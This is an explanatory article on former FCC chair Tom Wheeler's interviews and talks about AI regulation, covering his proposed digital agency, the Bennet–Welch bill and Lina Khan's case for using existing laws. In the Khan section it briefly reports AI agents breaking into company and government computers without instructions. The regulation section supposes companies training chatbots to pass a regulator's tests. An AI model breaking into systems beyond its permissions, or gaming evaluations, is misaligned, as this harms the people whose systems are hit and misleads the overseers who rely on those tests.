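# Tom Wheeler's interviews and podcast appearances on AI regulation

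## Who is Tom Wheeler, and where has he spoken about AI regulation?

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees telephone, broadcast, satellite and internet networks, from November 2013 to January 2017. In October 2023 he published *Techlash*, a book about the power of large technology companies. Since then he has argued in podcasts, press interviews, public events and university seminars that artificial intelligence (AI) needs a new kind of federal oversight and a new agency to run it.

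### From lobbyist to regulator

Wheeler spent much of his career representing industries that the FCC regulates. In 1976 he joined the cable television companies' trade association, now NCTA, and he was its president from 1979 to 1984. From 1992 to 2004 he ran CTIA, the trade association for mobile phone companies. Between those two jobs he started or managed several technology businesses, and from 2005 he worked at Core Capital Partners, a venture capital firm. He also raised more than $500,000 for Barack Obama's presidential campaigns. When Obama nominated him to lead the FCC in 2013, many people worried that a former industry lobbyist would favor his old employers.

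At first they seemed to be right. The big fight of his chairmanship was over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider must carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. A plan that leaked in April 2014 would have made it easier for websites to pay providers for faster delivery, and more than a hundred internet companies protested. That November Obama publicly asked for much stricter rules, and in February 2015 the commission adopted them. It put broadband providers under the part of the law that governs telephone companies, and banned blocking, deliberate slowing and paid priority. Republicans in Congress suspected Wheeler of taking orders from the White House, which he denied. His successor repealed the rules in December 2017.

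Tom Wheeler's Brookings profile lists him as a visiting fellow at the Washington think tank and a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. He also consults for Gerson Lehrman Group and Third Bridge, which sell investors access to industry insiders.

The FCC is an independent agency. The president nominates its commissioners, normally five, and the Senate confirms them, but they serve fixed terms and have traditionally not reported to the White House. Congress gives the agency a field to oversee and a standard to apply, and the commissioners write and enforce rules within that field by majority vote.

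Wheeler explained how courts review FCC decisions in Brookings' *What to expect from Trump's FCC* (2025), a March 2025 episode of the think tank's TechTank podcast. An FCC vote produces a final decision that a company can challenge in court, where judges ask whether the agency had the authority to act and whether it acted arbitrarily. Wheeler complained that Brendan Carr, the chairman whom President Trump had just appointed, had pressed broadcasters over their editorial choices and other companies over their diversity programs without holding a vote, which left courts with nothing to review. Carr's leverage came from the statute, which tells the FCC to act in the public interest, a standard that Wheeler called "vague beyond belief".

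By then, Wheeler said, the agency had lost its independence as well. One executive order made agencies seek White House approval in advance. A second let Trump's appointees repeal existing rules on their own authority. The Justice Department had also declared that the president could fire commissioners without cause. Wheeler wants Congress to set up another expert agency, so he has to address how quickly, by his own account, this one changed.

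### The argument before ChatGPT

Wheeler was making his historical case for new rules more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three of his talks from 2018 and 2019 already contain most of it.

The earliest interview is in the Shorenstein Center's *Tom Wheeler on the FCC, Net Neutrality, and Platform Regulation* (2018). Nicco Mele, the director of the center, which studies media and politics at the Harvard Kennedy School, interviewed Wheeler on 27 February 2018, when Wheeler was a fellow there. Wheeler first argued that people were losing the time to adjust that slow adoption of new technology used to give them. The telephone took 45 years to reach a quarter of American households, he said, and the smartphone took seven. Adoption has clearly sped up, though the comparison is not quite like for like, since the telephone companies had to run a wire to every house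 while smartphone makers sold to people who already had mobile coverage.

Wheeler also talked that day about who makes the rules, the question that later became the subtitle of *Techlash*. He said the owners of networks and platforms were making them, because "nobody has repealed the law of self-interest and economic incentive". He was angry that the FCC in Trump's first term had handed oversight of the internet to the Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer-protection and competition agency. He said the trade commission lacked regulatory authority, had no network expertise and had the rest of the economy to worry about. He thought outsiders did not need to see Facebook's algorithm, which was the company's property, but should be able to see its output through open software connections that would let watchdogs run their own analysis. His later proposals for AI also favor checking results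 and leaving the method to the company.

A year later, Wheeler had a book to promote, *From Gutenberg to Google*. Brookings' *How Can Public Policy Keep Up with Technological Change* (2019) is the transcript of an event on 12 March 2019. There he described two earlier network revolutions, the first brought by the printing press and the second by the railroad and telegraph, and said a third was starting as computing and communications merged. He argued that Americans invented antitrust law, consumer protection and worker protection because the rules of a farming and trading economy did not fit industrial capitalism, and that those newer rules no longer fit what he called "internet capitalism".

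He also argued, as he has continued to do, that networks transform society through their secondary effects, meaning the changes that come from how people use a technology, and never through the technology itself. Printing, for example, mattered because it let Martin Luther reach a mass audience with ideas that theologians had been sharing for years.

The moderator, the columnist E.J. Dionne, countered that his parents may have lived through a bigger change. Born in 1911 and 1913, they saw the arrival of electricity, cars, modern sanitation, radio and television. Wheeler largely conceded the point. He said his book argued that the present had not yet reached a moment like the earlier two, though it was on the cusp of one.

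Carnegie Council's *From Gutenberg to Google* (2019), the transcript of an April 2019 talk hosted by Joanne Myers, has the same story with better numbers. Two blacksmiths needed about 118 hours to make a plow by hand. In a factory, 52 men split the work into 97 tasks and made the same plow in three and three-quarter hours. The railroad carried the factory's plows to customers everywhere, which ended the blacksmith's role as a local plow maker. Wheeler's point was that the railroad did this indirectly, by making the factories worthwhile.

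Wheeler also discussed AI briefly in the Carnegie talk. He noted that software was already writing financial reports and sports scores for newspapers. He listed AI as one of four things to watch, alongside smarter networks, blockchain and cybersecurity, and described it as computing power and stored data that let an algorithm make a fairly good prediction. He spent more time on data, saying that a handful of companies were using their hoard of personal information to control markets.

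So Wheeler's case for regulating AI grew out of an argument he had developed before ChatGPT, about fast-spreading networks whose owners set the terms. AI later became the newest and largest example. It is less clear whether a theory he built around railroads and Facebook accounts for what is new about AI.

### *Techlash* and the appearances since 2023

In *Techlash*, which the Brookings press released on 15 October 2023, Wheeler (2023) compares the present, which he calls the digital Gilded Age, with the Gilded Age, the American industrial boom of the late nineteenth century. He wants to replace industrial-era regulation, his term for the older approach of detailed, fixed rules that tell companies how to operate. He proposes a faster process that sets codes of conduct under government supervision and then enforces them.

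The book is about technology companies in general, but it was published during a debate about AI. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Four days later, Obama listed Wheeler's book among what he was reading about the rise of AI. At least eleven of Wheeler's talks and interviews took place or came out between 12 October and 4 December.

The Washington Post interviewed Wheeler on 12 October, before his Harvard seminars on AI and on *Techlash*. The seminars took place at the Kennedy School's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government, where he is a senior research fellow. A different Kennedy School center, the Shorenstein Center, hosted the 2018 talk and, in 2025, a podcast about the FCC. Harvard Kennedy School's *Tech & Regulation Seminar* (2023) announced the AI seminar under a title that sums up Wheeler's position, that AI matters too much to be left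 without rules or to be given bad ones. He presented *Techlash* at the Mossavar-Rahmani Center on 13 November. Two days later he joined Senator Peter Welch to discuss the Digital Platform Commission Act, Welch's bill with Senator Michael Bennet to create a federal agency for digital platforms. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) held a further seminar on whether the Telecommunications Act of 1996 offers lessons for writing an AI law.

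Both senators also appeared at the launch, Brookings' *Techlash* event in Washington on 31 October. Two days later, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin questioned Wheeler about Biden's order on their podcast, Your Undivided Attention, in Center for Humane Technology's *A First Step Toward AI Regulation with Tom Wheeler* (2023). Hidden Forces' *Who Makes The Rules In The Digital Gilded Age* (2023) is a two-hour conversation that covers specific proposals for social media and AI in its second half. The following spring, Wheeler talked to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about Congress's attempts to regulate AI. He said that the web, which developers had scraped to build AI models, "is now being eaten by its offspring".

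Several smaller outlets hosted him the same autumn. Emily Olman interviewed him for AR Insider's *In a New Gilded Age, Who Makes the Rules* (2023) after coming across his long essay on AI and the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world. League of Women Voters of Maine's *Let's Talk About Digital Threats to Democracy* (2023) was an online book talk on 20 November. podcast.show (2023) carries his 29 November episode of America Trends, and AI and the Future of Work's *Tom Wheeler, former FCC Chairman, CEO, VC, and author of Techlash* (2023) came out on 4 December.

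Wheeler has been a guest on TechTank, the Brookings podcast, several times, but only some of his episodes concern AI. Brookings' *Twitter, Trump, and online speech* deals with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Chartable, a podcast directory, dates it to 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release, and also lists a metaverse episode with Wheeler from May 2022. His 2023 episode touching on AI, Brookings' *AI rules for the metaverse* (2023), came out that summer. TechTank covered AI regulation in the autumn, with guests including Representatives Ted Lieu and Yvette Clarke, but Chartable lists no episode with Wheeler in those months. He returned for the FCC conversation of March 2025 and again for Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*. Brookings' *TechTank* episode list describes that last conversation, with his colleague Bill Galston, as a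 discussion of safety and competition together. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Full transcripts exist for the two 2019 talks, the Lawfare interview and the last two TechTank episodes. The Hidden Forces transcript is available only to subscribers. The autumn 2023 seminars at Harvard have videos with a few lines of description, so Wheeler's exact wording there is harder to establish than in his earlier or later appearances.

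| Date | Venue | Host or moderator | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb 2018 | Shorenstein Center, Harvard | Nicco Mele | FCC, net neutrality, platforms | Highlights, audio |
| 12 Mar 2019 | Brookings | E.J. Dionne | *From Gutenberg to Google* | Full transcript |
| Apr 2019 | Carnegie Council | Joanne Myers | *From Gutenberg to Google* | Full transcript |
| 28 Nov 2022 | TechTank, Brookings | Darrell West | Twitter under Musk | Summary, audio |
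| 31 Jul 2023 | TechTank, Brookings | Nicol Turner Lee | AI and the metaverse | Summary, audio |
| 12 Oct 2023 | Washington Post | – | Technology policy | Press interview |
| 16 Oct 2023 | Mossavar-Rahmani Center, Harvard Kennedy School | – | AI regulation | Announcement, video |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Brookings | Cecilia Kang | *Techlash* launch | Summary |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Your Undivided Attention, Center for Humane Technology | Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin | Biden's AI order | Summary, audio |
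| 13 Nov 2023 | Mossavar-Rahmani Center | – | *Techlash* | Summary, video |
| 15 Nov 2023 | Mossavar-Rahmani Center | John Haigh | Digital Platform Commission Act | Summary, video |
| 4 Dec 2023 | Hidden Forces | Demetri Kofinas | *Techlash*, social media, AI | Summary; subscriber transcript |
| 2023 or 2024 | Stay Tuned in Brief | Preet Bharara | AI regulation | Podcast |
| 2023 or 2024 | POLITICO Tech | Steven Overly | AI regulation | Podcast |
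| 2024 | Yahoo Finance | – | AI regulation | Interview |
| 30 May 2024 | Lawfare | Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein | *Techlash*, Congress and AI | Full transcript |
| 10 Mar 2025 | TechTank, Brookings | Nicol Turner Lee | Trump's FCC | Full transcript |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Brussels | – | AI | Speech |
| 2 Feb 2026 | Mossavar-Rahmani Center, Harvard Kennedy School | John Haigh | AI and the 1996 Telecommunications Act | Announcement |
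| Sep 2026 | TechTank, Brookings | Darrell West | Existential risk from AI | Full transcript |
| 3 Nov 2026 | The Currency, an Irish business publication | – | AI | Interview |

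## Why does he say existing laws and agencies cannot handle AI?

Wheeler argues that the inventors and investors behind a new technology set its early rules, and that government steps in when those rules eventually begin to hurt other people. When Congress did this in the industrial era, he says, it built agencies that worked like the companies of the day, and those agencies are too rigid and slow for AI. He was already applying this argument to AI in the spring of 2023, when *Wheeler re-ups call for new digital agency* (Mitchell, 2023) quoted him as writing that oversight systems from the industrial revolution were "no match for the AI revolution".

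### The Gilded Age and its agencies

Wheeler made the historical part of his argument at the Brookings launch of *Techlash*, where he said why he thinks the present resembles the Gilded Age. The period's name comes from a novel that Mark Twain co-wrote, and Wheeler explained that to gild something is to paint gold over what isn't gold. In both periods, technology brought new business models, low prices and a faster pace of life, but also monopolies, ruined small businesses and wide gaps in wealth. The yellow journalism of the 1890s was a forerunner of fake news.

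Wheeler does not blame innovators for making the rules at first. He said they see where things are going and their ideas move everyone forward. Problems arise later, when their rules "run up against the rights of individuals and the public interest".

Opponents of regulation can make the same comparison. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, quotes an 1881 Atlantic article warning that "the forces of capital and industry have outgrown the forces of our government", but recommends self-regulation for AI. The comparison alone therefore doesn't justify a particular policy, and Wheeler's case depends more on what he says about the agencies that came out of the first Gilded Age.

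Wheeler gives his most detailed account of existing agencies in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024). He said that regulators come to resemble the companies they oversee, the way owners resemble their pets. Industrial companies followed the engineer Frederick Taylor, whose "scientific management" prescribed each step of a job. Supervisors checked that workers followed the steps, and managers checked the supervisors. The goal, in Wheeler's words, was "to wring out initiative". Congress copied the method, and its agencies told companies how to operate in the hope of getting good results in the market.

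The dates don't fit this explanation well. In 1887, Congress created the first big federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to oversee the railroads. Taylor didn't publish *The Principles of Scientific Management* until 1911. The railroads did have strict hierarchies and thick rulebooks long before Taylor, as Wheeler could reply, but Congress did not write its early laws in that style. In 1914 it banned "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left the phrase undefined because legislators expected companies to keep inventing new unfair methods.

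The agencies added much of the detail later. Much of their slowness comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which makes an agency publish most new rules as proposals, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Kevin Frazier, one of the Lawfare hosts, suggested in the interview that the act makes agencies more like a pet sloth than a pet cheetah. Wheeler describes the agencies' behavior well, but factory management explains it less well than he suggests. The new agency he proposes would be just as slow unless Congress also gave it a new procedure, which he does want.

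Wheeler bases this view on his own experience at the FCC. He told the Brookings audience that he learned the lesson by applying a statute from 1934, "when television didn't even exist". In fact, experimental stations were broadcasting television in the United States by 1928, though regular commercial service began only in 1941. The example also works partly against him, because the 1934 Communications Act defined radio communication to include the transmission of pictures, so the FCC could regulate television without a new law.

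The internet is a better example. Congress last overhauled the act in 1996, when, as Wheeler put it, "the internet was AOL", and the text does not make clear whether broadband is a telephone-like service. The net neutrality decisions of 2015 and 2017 both depended on that question. The FCC reversed itself again in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down that decision in January 2025. For ten years, companies and users did not know which rules would last.

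Wheeler adds that an agency's staff, the judges who review its decisions and the members of Congress who oversee it all still hold what he calls "analog assumptions". As chairman, he said, he was constantly answering complaints from Congress about his approach to the internet.

### Does technology now move too fast?

Wheeler likes to sum up the mismatch with a line he credits to Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under Bill Clinton. She told him, at a session on technology and diplomacy, that people take 21st-century challenges, define them in 20th-century terms and propose 19th-century solutions. In public, Albright tended to say instead that citizens talk to their governments on 21st-century technology, while the governments listen on 20th-century technology and give 19th-century responses. Her complaint was that governments listen poorly to their citizens, and Wheeler has made it about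 outdated law.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and the other Lawfare host, questioned the slogan. He said technology changed enormously between the late 19th century and 1960, perhaps more than it is changing now, and asked why Wheeler called that period's regulation sclerotic. Wheeler agreed that a lot had changed but said the change was slower, and he gave two examples.

One was electricity. He said a classic study by "a guy at Stanford" found that electricity took 40 years to really reach the shop floor. He almost certainly meant the economic historian Paul David, who asked in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* why computers had not yet raised productivity. David's 40 years ran from the first central power stations, in the early 1880s, to the early 1920s, when electrification produced a large gain in factory productivity. By then electric motors supplied a little over half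 of the mechanical power in factories, so electricity had reached many shop floors well before the 40 years were up. The gain came late because owners had to rebuild factories laid out around a single steam engine, with shafts and belts running to every machine.

That explanation should make Wheeler a little cautious. If reorganizing the work was the slow part, companies might also take a long time to reorganize around AI, even if their employees start using it quickly.

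His other example was that it took 125 years for a billion people to get telephones, and less than six for a billion to use Android, which he called an app but which is Google's operating system for phones. The numbers are about right. The world passed a billion landlines around 2001, 125 years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent, and Google announced a billion monthly Android users in June 2014, less than six years after the first Android phone went on sale. But a landline often served a whole household, so a billion people had access to a telephone well before 2001. The world also had only about 1.6 billion people in 1900. Like his 2018 comparison of telephones and smartphones, this one leaves out the networks that were already in place. It shows that software spreads quickly once the infrastructure exists, which does apply to AI, but it exaggerates how much change has sped up.

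Television is a harder case for Wheeler. About 9 percent of American homes had a set in 1950 and about 87 percent had one in 1960, during the period Rozenshtein asked about. Regulators have therefore faced a technology that spread across the country in a decade before, though they didn't handle it especially well. In 1948 the FCC stopped licensing new stations while it worked out how to share the airwaves. It expected the pause to last some months, but it lasted until 1952.

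This supports the other half of Wheeler's reply to Rozenshtein, where he said that industrial-era agencies tended to wait for serious abuse before acting, and then acted slowly. Those faults would be worth fixing even if AI were no faster than television.

He also argues that digital companies are a different kind of business from industrial ones. Industrial assets were things "you could stub your toe on", such as coal and oil, and companies won by producing on a large scale. Digital companies make money by pairing things, and he described AI as pairing a query with a lot of data to get an answer. That description fits a search engine fairly well but fits an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself, much less well, so it does little to explain why AI in particular needs new law.

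### Three kinds of AI problem

When Rozenshtein asked whether AI was a new challenge or another chapter in an old one, Wheeler divided its problems into three groups. He thought existing statutes were probably enough for acts that are illegal however people commit them, such as fraud and discrimination. He also thought the agencies that regulate road safety and food and drugs already had the authority to deal with AI in cars and medical devices. His claim that existing law cannot handle AI therefore applies to only some of the problems AI raises.

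Wheeler was much more worried about issues that the country has been "sweeping under the rug for the last 25 years" (privacy, competition, and truth and trust). At the Brookings launch, he said these problems both feed AI and get worse because of it. For example, companies train models on information that people put online without expecting this use, and the models then give companies new reasons to collect more. On CAFE's podcast Stay Tuned with the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara, he said that his information and Bharara's had become "the corporate asset of another entity beyond my control".

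He calls the third kind unknown unknowns, the effects of AI that nobody can predict but that government should have the tools to deal with when they arrive. His example, in May 2024, was the decline of the web as people get answers from AI instead of visiting sites. He wondered what that would do to publishers and to people who sell their crafts on Etsy. The problem was not really unknown, since he could already describe it, but his point was that no agency had the job of dealing with it.

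### Lina Khan's case for using the laws that exist

Wheeler quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), when discussing acts that are already illegal. She liked to say that existing law has no AI exception. In the autumn of 2026, after leaving office, Khan based a much larger argument on that sentence. By then, AI agents had broken into the computers of several companies and of government agencies in Australia, and politicians were debating new laws.

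In a post of 13 September, Lina Khan said law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or unvetted products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold candy to children with a lottery element. Its rivals had to copy a practice they thought wrong or lose business, and the court held that the FTC could forbid the practice as an unfair method of competition. Khan sees the same pattern when one AI company takes a risk knowing it may push the others to follow.

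She relied on the law whose key phrase Congress left open in 1914, so her argument directly challenges the idea that industrial-era law is too rigid for new technology. But AI models are very different from penny candy, and a court might not accept her argument.

She went further that October, when NPR interviewed her about an op-ed headlined "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants" (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). Three days later, she listed some of those laws on television, naming laws on product liability, consumer protection, civil wrongs, cybersecurity breaches and public nuisance (ABC News, 2026, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*). She said the FTC had, under her, brought cases against companies that failed to protect their systems properly, and she saw a close analogy with companies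 that release AI agents without enough safeguards.

The host, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether a company could be liable for an agent that went rogue when nobody intended it to. Khan said private lawsuits were already raising the question, and that a company's position gets worse if its agents keep going rogue and it changes nothing. Wheeler's division is less clear in such cases. Breaking into a computer is plainly illegal, but the main federal hacking statute applies to people who do it intentionally, and it is not obvious who meets that test when an agent breaks in without instructions.

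Khan does not claim that existing laws are enough. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), an article on the same interview, she also says "Congress needs to legislate" and compares AI to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Wheeler would agree with all of this. They also agree about self-regulation. Khan dismissed a voluntary accord that AI leaders had signed at the White House in late September, which President Trump called "morally" binding. Wheeler states his view in the title of his Brookings essay, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

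They differ over how much to expect from enforcement in the meantime. Most of the laws on Khan's list apply after somebody has been harmed, but Wheeler wants companies to meet a standard before then. *Too little, too late*, which he wrote with Bill Baer, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Obama, argues that going to court afterwards is too slow in technology markets generally.

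The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies only in September 2025. ChatGPT appeared during the case and changed the market the judge was trying to repair. In *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) concluded from this case that Congress had to quickly define how competition should work in AI.

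Khan's own remarks give another reason for doubt. She told ABC to take the FTC's new investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair had said that Trump decides what it does. Good laws achieve little if the people in charge won't enforce them, and that would include any new law Wheeler got.

### What happened to Biden's order

Wheeler was enthusiastic about the 2023 executive order but thought most of it was unenforceable. He told the Brookings audience that the order got its "enforceable teeth" from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president place requirements on industry, and that the rest was aspirational. The order used the act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of their safety tests.

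On CAFE's podcast, Wheeler called the rest of Biden's executive order "hortatory". It told agencies to study things, write guidance and use the government's buying power. His description is slightly unfair, since such instructions bind the agencies, and federal contracts can influence what companies build. But the instructions put no direct duty on an AI company. Wheeler also warned that "the next person who comes in can undo it", and said Biden himself had told senators they needed to pass a law.

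Trump revoked the order, including its enforceable part, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for the safety reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Trump later issued his own AI orders, one of which was even weaker in this respect. WHQR (2026), a public radio station in North Carolina, carried an NPR interview about his June 2026 order, which asks AI companies to submit products for review. The guest called it an important first step but stressed that "this is not regulation".

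Wheeler makes a similar complaint about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. At the Brookings event, the moderator, Cecilia Kang, asked why Congress shouldn't simply give NIST more money, and mentioned that Google favored a system centered on NIST. Wheeler praised the agency's expertise. As FCC chairman, he had used its cybersecurity framework to tell network companies how to secure their systems. But NIST cannot check whether a company follows its advice or punish one that doesn't.

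Other authorities can give NIST's advice legal effect. In 2017, Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, and Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave companies a legal defense if they followed its AI framework. In both cases, someone with legal power had to act first, which broadly fits Wheeler's argument.

### Who makes the rules if Congress does not

Wheeler thinks the United States loses influence abroad when it has no rules at home. At the launch he compared AI diplomacy with the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where the Allies designed the postwar financial system. He said they met two weeks after D-Day, but the conference opened on 1 July, about three and a half weeks after the 6 June landings. The error doesn't affect his point that a country has to know its own policy before it can lead others. American officials had been drafting their plan for more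 than two years. But their country was also lending everyone else money, which probably mattered at least as much.

In late 2023 he told Bharara that Europe and China were both well ahead, and that a policy the next president could cancel would not earn the United States a seat at the table. He was blunter by 2024, when he told Yahoo Finance that American policymakers had "failed", according to the radio trade magazine Radio Ink. He said other nations and individual states were writing the rules instead, which would cause trouble for technology companies that rely on a uniform market. He praised the European Union's approach as much more agile.

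He hasn't changed his mind since. In *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, published on 3 November, McCarthy (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we have a lot to learn from the EU". The EU has also struggled to move quickly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

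In the United States, the states have acted as Wheeler predicted, with California and New York both passing laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. He called lawmaking during technological change important but risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today.

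Something similar happened in the first Gilded Age, when Midwestern states began to regulate railroad rates in the 1870s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not set rates for journeys across state lines, and within four months Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI before Congress has set national rules. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the order he signed in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump directed officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a national framework, which Congress would still have to pass.

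## What would his new agency do, and how does he answer objections?

Wheeler wants Congress to create a federal digital agency, staffed by technical experts, that would set standards for digital platforms and AI companies and enforce them before anyone is harmed. He has explained in some detail how the agency would work, but has said less about how it would attract experts or get through Congress. Events since 2025 have also made it much harder to keep such an agency independent of the president.

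### Results instead of instructions

Wheeler told Frazier and colleagues in 2024 that the agency should be "staffed with digital expertise using digital technology". Its staff might, for instance, use AI to follow the market and spot problems. They would address the biggest risks first and share their expertise with other agencies, such as those that oversee road safety and medical devices.

The agency's main tool would be the behavioral code, an enforceable standard that sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. Wheeler calls this the inverse of industrial-era regulation. The company would have to show the agency how it was meeting the standard. The agency would also act before damage occurs, whereas antitrust enforcers usually act afterward.

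He takes the idea from mobile phones. He said that phones work almost everywhere because companies developed technical standards together, and that they moved from 1G to 5G because companies kept revising those standards as technology changed. But the first mobile networks used several incompatible systems, and American carriers then split between two rival 2G standards while Wheeler was running their trade association. As a result, a Verizon phone often wouldn't work on AT&T's network.

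The industry did mostly converge by 4G, but it had a commercial reason to, since a phone is worth more if it connects to more networks. An AI company gains much less by agreeing to an expensive safety standard, especially if its rivals might ignore it. Government would have to apply the pressure, which is presumably why Wheeler wants his standards to be enforceable.

A hypothetical example, not Wheeler's own, shows how the two methods differ. Suppose regulators worry about how chatbots respond to teenagers who talk about suicide. An industrial-era agency might list the phrases that must trigger a warning and prescribe the warning's wording. Inspectors would check that each company followed the list. If teenagers used new slang, a company could obey every rule and still fail them, and the agency would have to begin the slow process of changing its rules.

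Under a behavioral code, the agency would require chatbots to reliably recognize when a teenager is at risk and direct them to help. Each company would choose its own method, keep it up to date with new slang, and report its test results. The agency's staff would also run test conversations. But someone would have to define "reliably." If the agency sets a pass mark, it also has to choose the test conversations, and companies may train their chatbots to pass those tests. If it doesn't set one, companies will learn the standard only when they are fined. The tests would probably need much of the detail that Wheeler wants to take out of the rules.

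### The duty of care and the European examples

When Preet Bharara asked on CAFE's podcast what Congress should do first, Wheeler named a duty of care, a legal obligation to foresee the harm one's product may do and to reduce it in advance. He credited Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, with raising the idea that same day. The duty comes from English common law, and courts mostly apply it after an injury, but Wheeler wants a regulator to apply it earlier. He told the Lawfare hosts that when he was a software executive, the thrill was in getting something to work, and nobody thought about the effects.

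He thinks Europe already regulates in this way. He cited the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content. The Digital Services Act fits his description well, because it makes the largest platforms assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for an outside audit. The Digital Markets Act fits less well. It makes companies demonstrate that they comply, but it also contains a long list of specific things they must and must not do. Enforcement has not been especially fast either. The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later.

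Wheeler's British example is Ofcom, the communications regulator. He had just visited its head, Melanie Dawes, in London. Parliament had given her what he called the "ungodly assignment" of carrying out the Online Safety Act. As he saw it, she could make decisions about speech herself or set a process for platforms to follow when they made their own. He preferred the process but called it a work in progress. When Kevin Frazier asked how he would protect the quality of information if he were philosopher king, Wheeler admitted he didn't have the answer.

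Ofcom has since combined the two methods that Wheeler contrasts. In April 2025 it published child-protection codes containing more than 40 specific measures. A platform that adopts the relevant measures counts as complying with the law. It may use other methods but has to justify them. Most companies will probably adopt the measures because that is safer, so a flexible standard can unintentionally become a detailed rulebook.

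Wheeler drew a different lesson from Europe in a Brussels speech, *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). He recalled meeting European telecoms regulators soon after the FCC adopted its net neutrality rules. They issued guidance centrally and left enforcement to each country, which gave them "not identical rules, but compatible ones". He thinks this matters even more now that the US and Europe are writing AI policy. But the EU has partly moved away from that model for the biggest technology companies. The Commission itself enforces the Digital Markets Act and the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act, partly because many governments thought Ireland, where several of the companies have their European headquarters, had enforced privacy law too slowly.

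### The bill that would create it

Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch put much of this into the Digital Platform Commission Act. At the Brookings launch of *Techlash*, Wheeler said the bill's most important feature was how the agency would work, more than the creation of an agency. Bennet called Wheeler the father of the idea. But in a Senate speech, *Digital Platforms*, Bennet (2023) described the proposal as "an FCC for digital platforms", which is slightly awkward for Wheeler, who uses the FCC to show what is wrong with older agencies.

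The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) describes a commission of five members, no more than three of them from one party. It would oversee digital platforms, with extra rules for the most important ones, and could fine a company up to 15 percent of its global revenue in a year. Its budget would grow from $100 million to $500 million over five years.

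An 18-member Code Council would draft the behavioral codes. Platforms would hold six seats, public interest groups and independent academics another six, and technical experts the rest. The council would have six months to a year to propose a code, and the commissioners would then have 45 to 90 days to accept or reject it, so a code would take seven and a half to fifteen months. That is quick for a federal agency, but an AI company can release several new models in that time.

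The bill is weaker than Wheeler's description in one important way. U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) mentions the duty of care only in a "sense of Congress" passage, which has no binding force. Under that passage, the commission should base its policies on the duty where that is "relevant and practical". Companies would have no such duty until the commissioners wrote one.

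It also isn't clear how much of the AI industry the bill covers. Its definition of a platform includes services that offer content generated mainly by algorithms, so a consumer chatbot probably counts. The bill may not cover a company that is still testing a model in its own data center or that publishes one for others to download.

Bennet first introduced the bill in 2022 and brought back an updated version with Welch on 18 May 2023. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* lists a single action, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and as of December 2026 the senators do not appear to have reintroduced it.

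### Why one agency, and who would work there?

Alan Rozenshtein asked Wheeler why he wanted one new agency rather than more experts in the existing ones. He suggested that a gridlocked Congress would find it easier to add experts, and that AI has too many uses for any single agency to understand, noting that the government has no department of computers.

Wheeler replied that the agency would be a resource for other agencies and would focus on a limited set of goals. This is a good answer to the point about expertise. The bill would require the commission to help any agency that asked, and would leave drugs and cars to the regulators who know them. But it would also require other agencies to consult the commission whenever they investigated a platform, which could slow them down. Wheeler didn't really respond to the point about gridlock.

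Wheeler found the objection about pay harder to answer. At the Brookings launch, Cecilia Kang asked how government could compete with the very high salaries that AI companies offer. Bennet answered her, conceding that "we can't afford the people that we need" but saying he hoped the mission would attract them. Rozenshtein put the same question to Wheeler the next year, adding that the computing power for AI research could soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Wheeler said the government had to try, and should make a specific effort to attract and pay experts. He argued that if a government program could sequence the human genome, "we ought to be able to figure out how to deal with AI".

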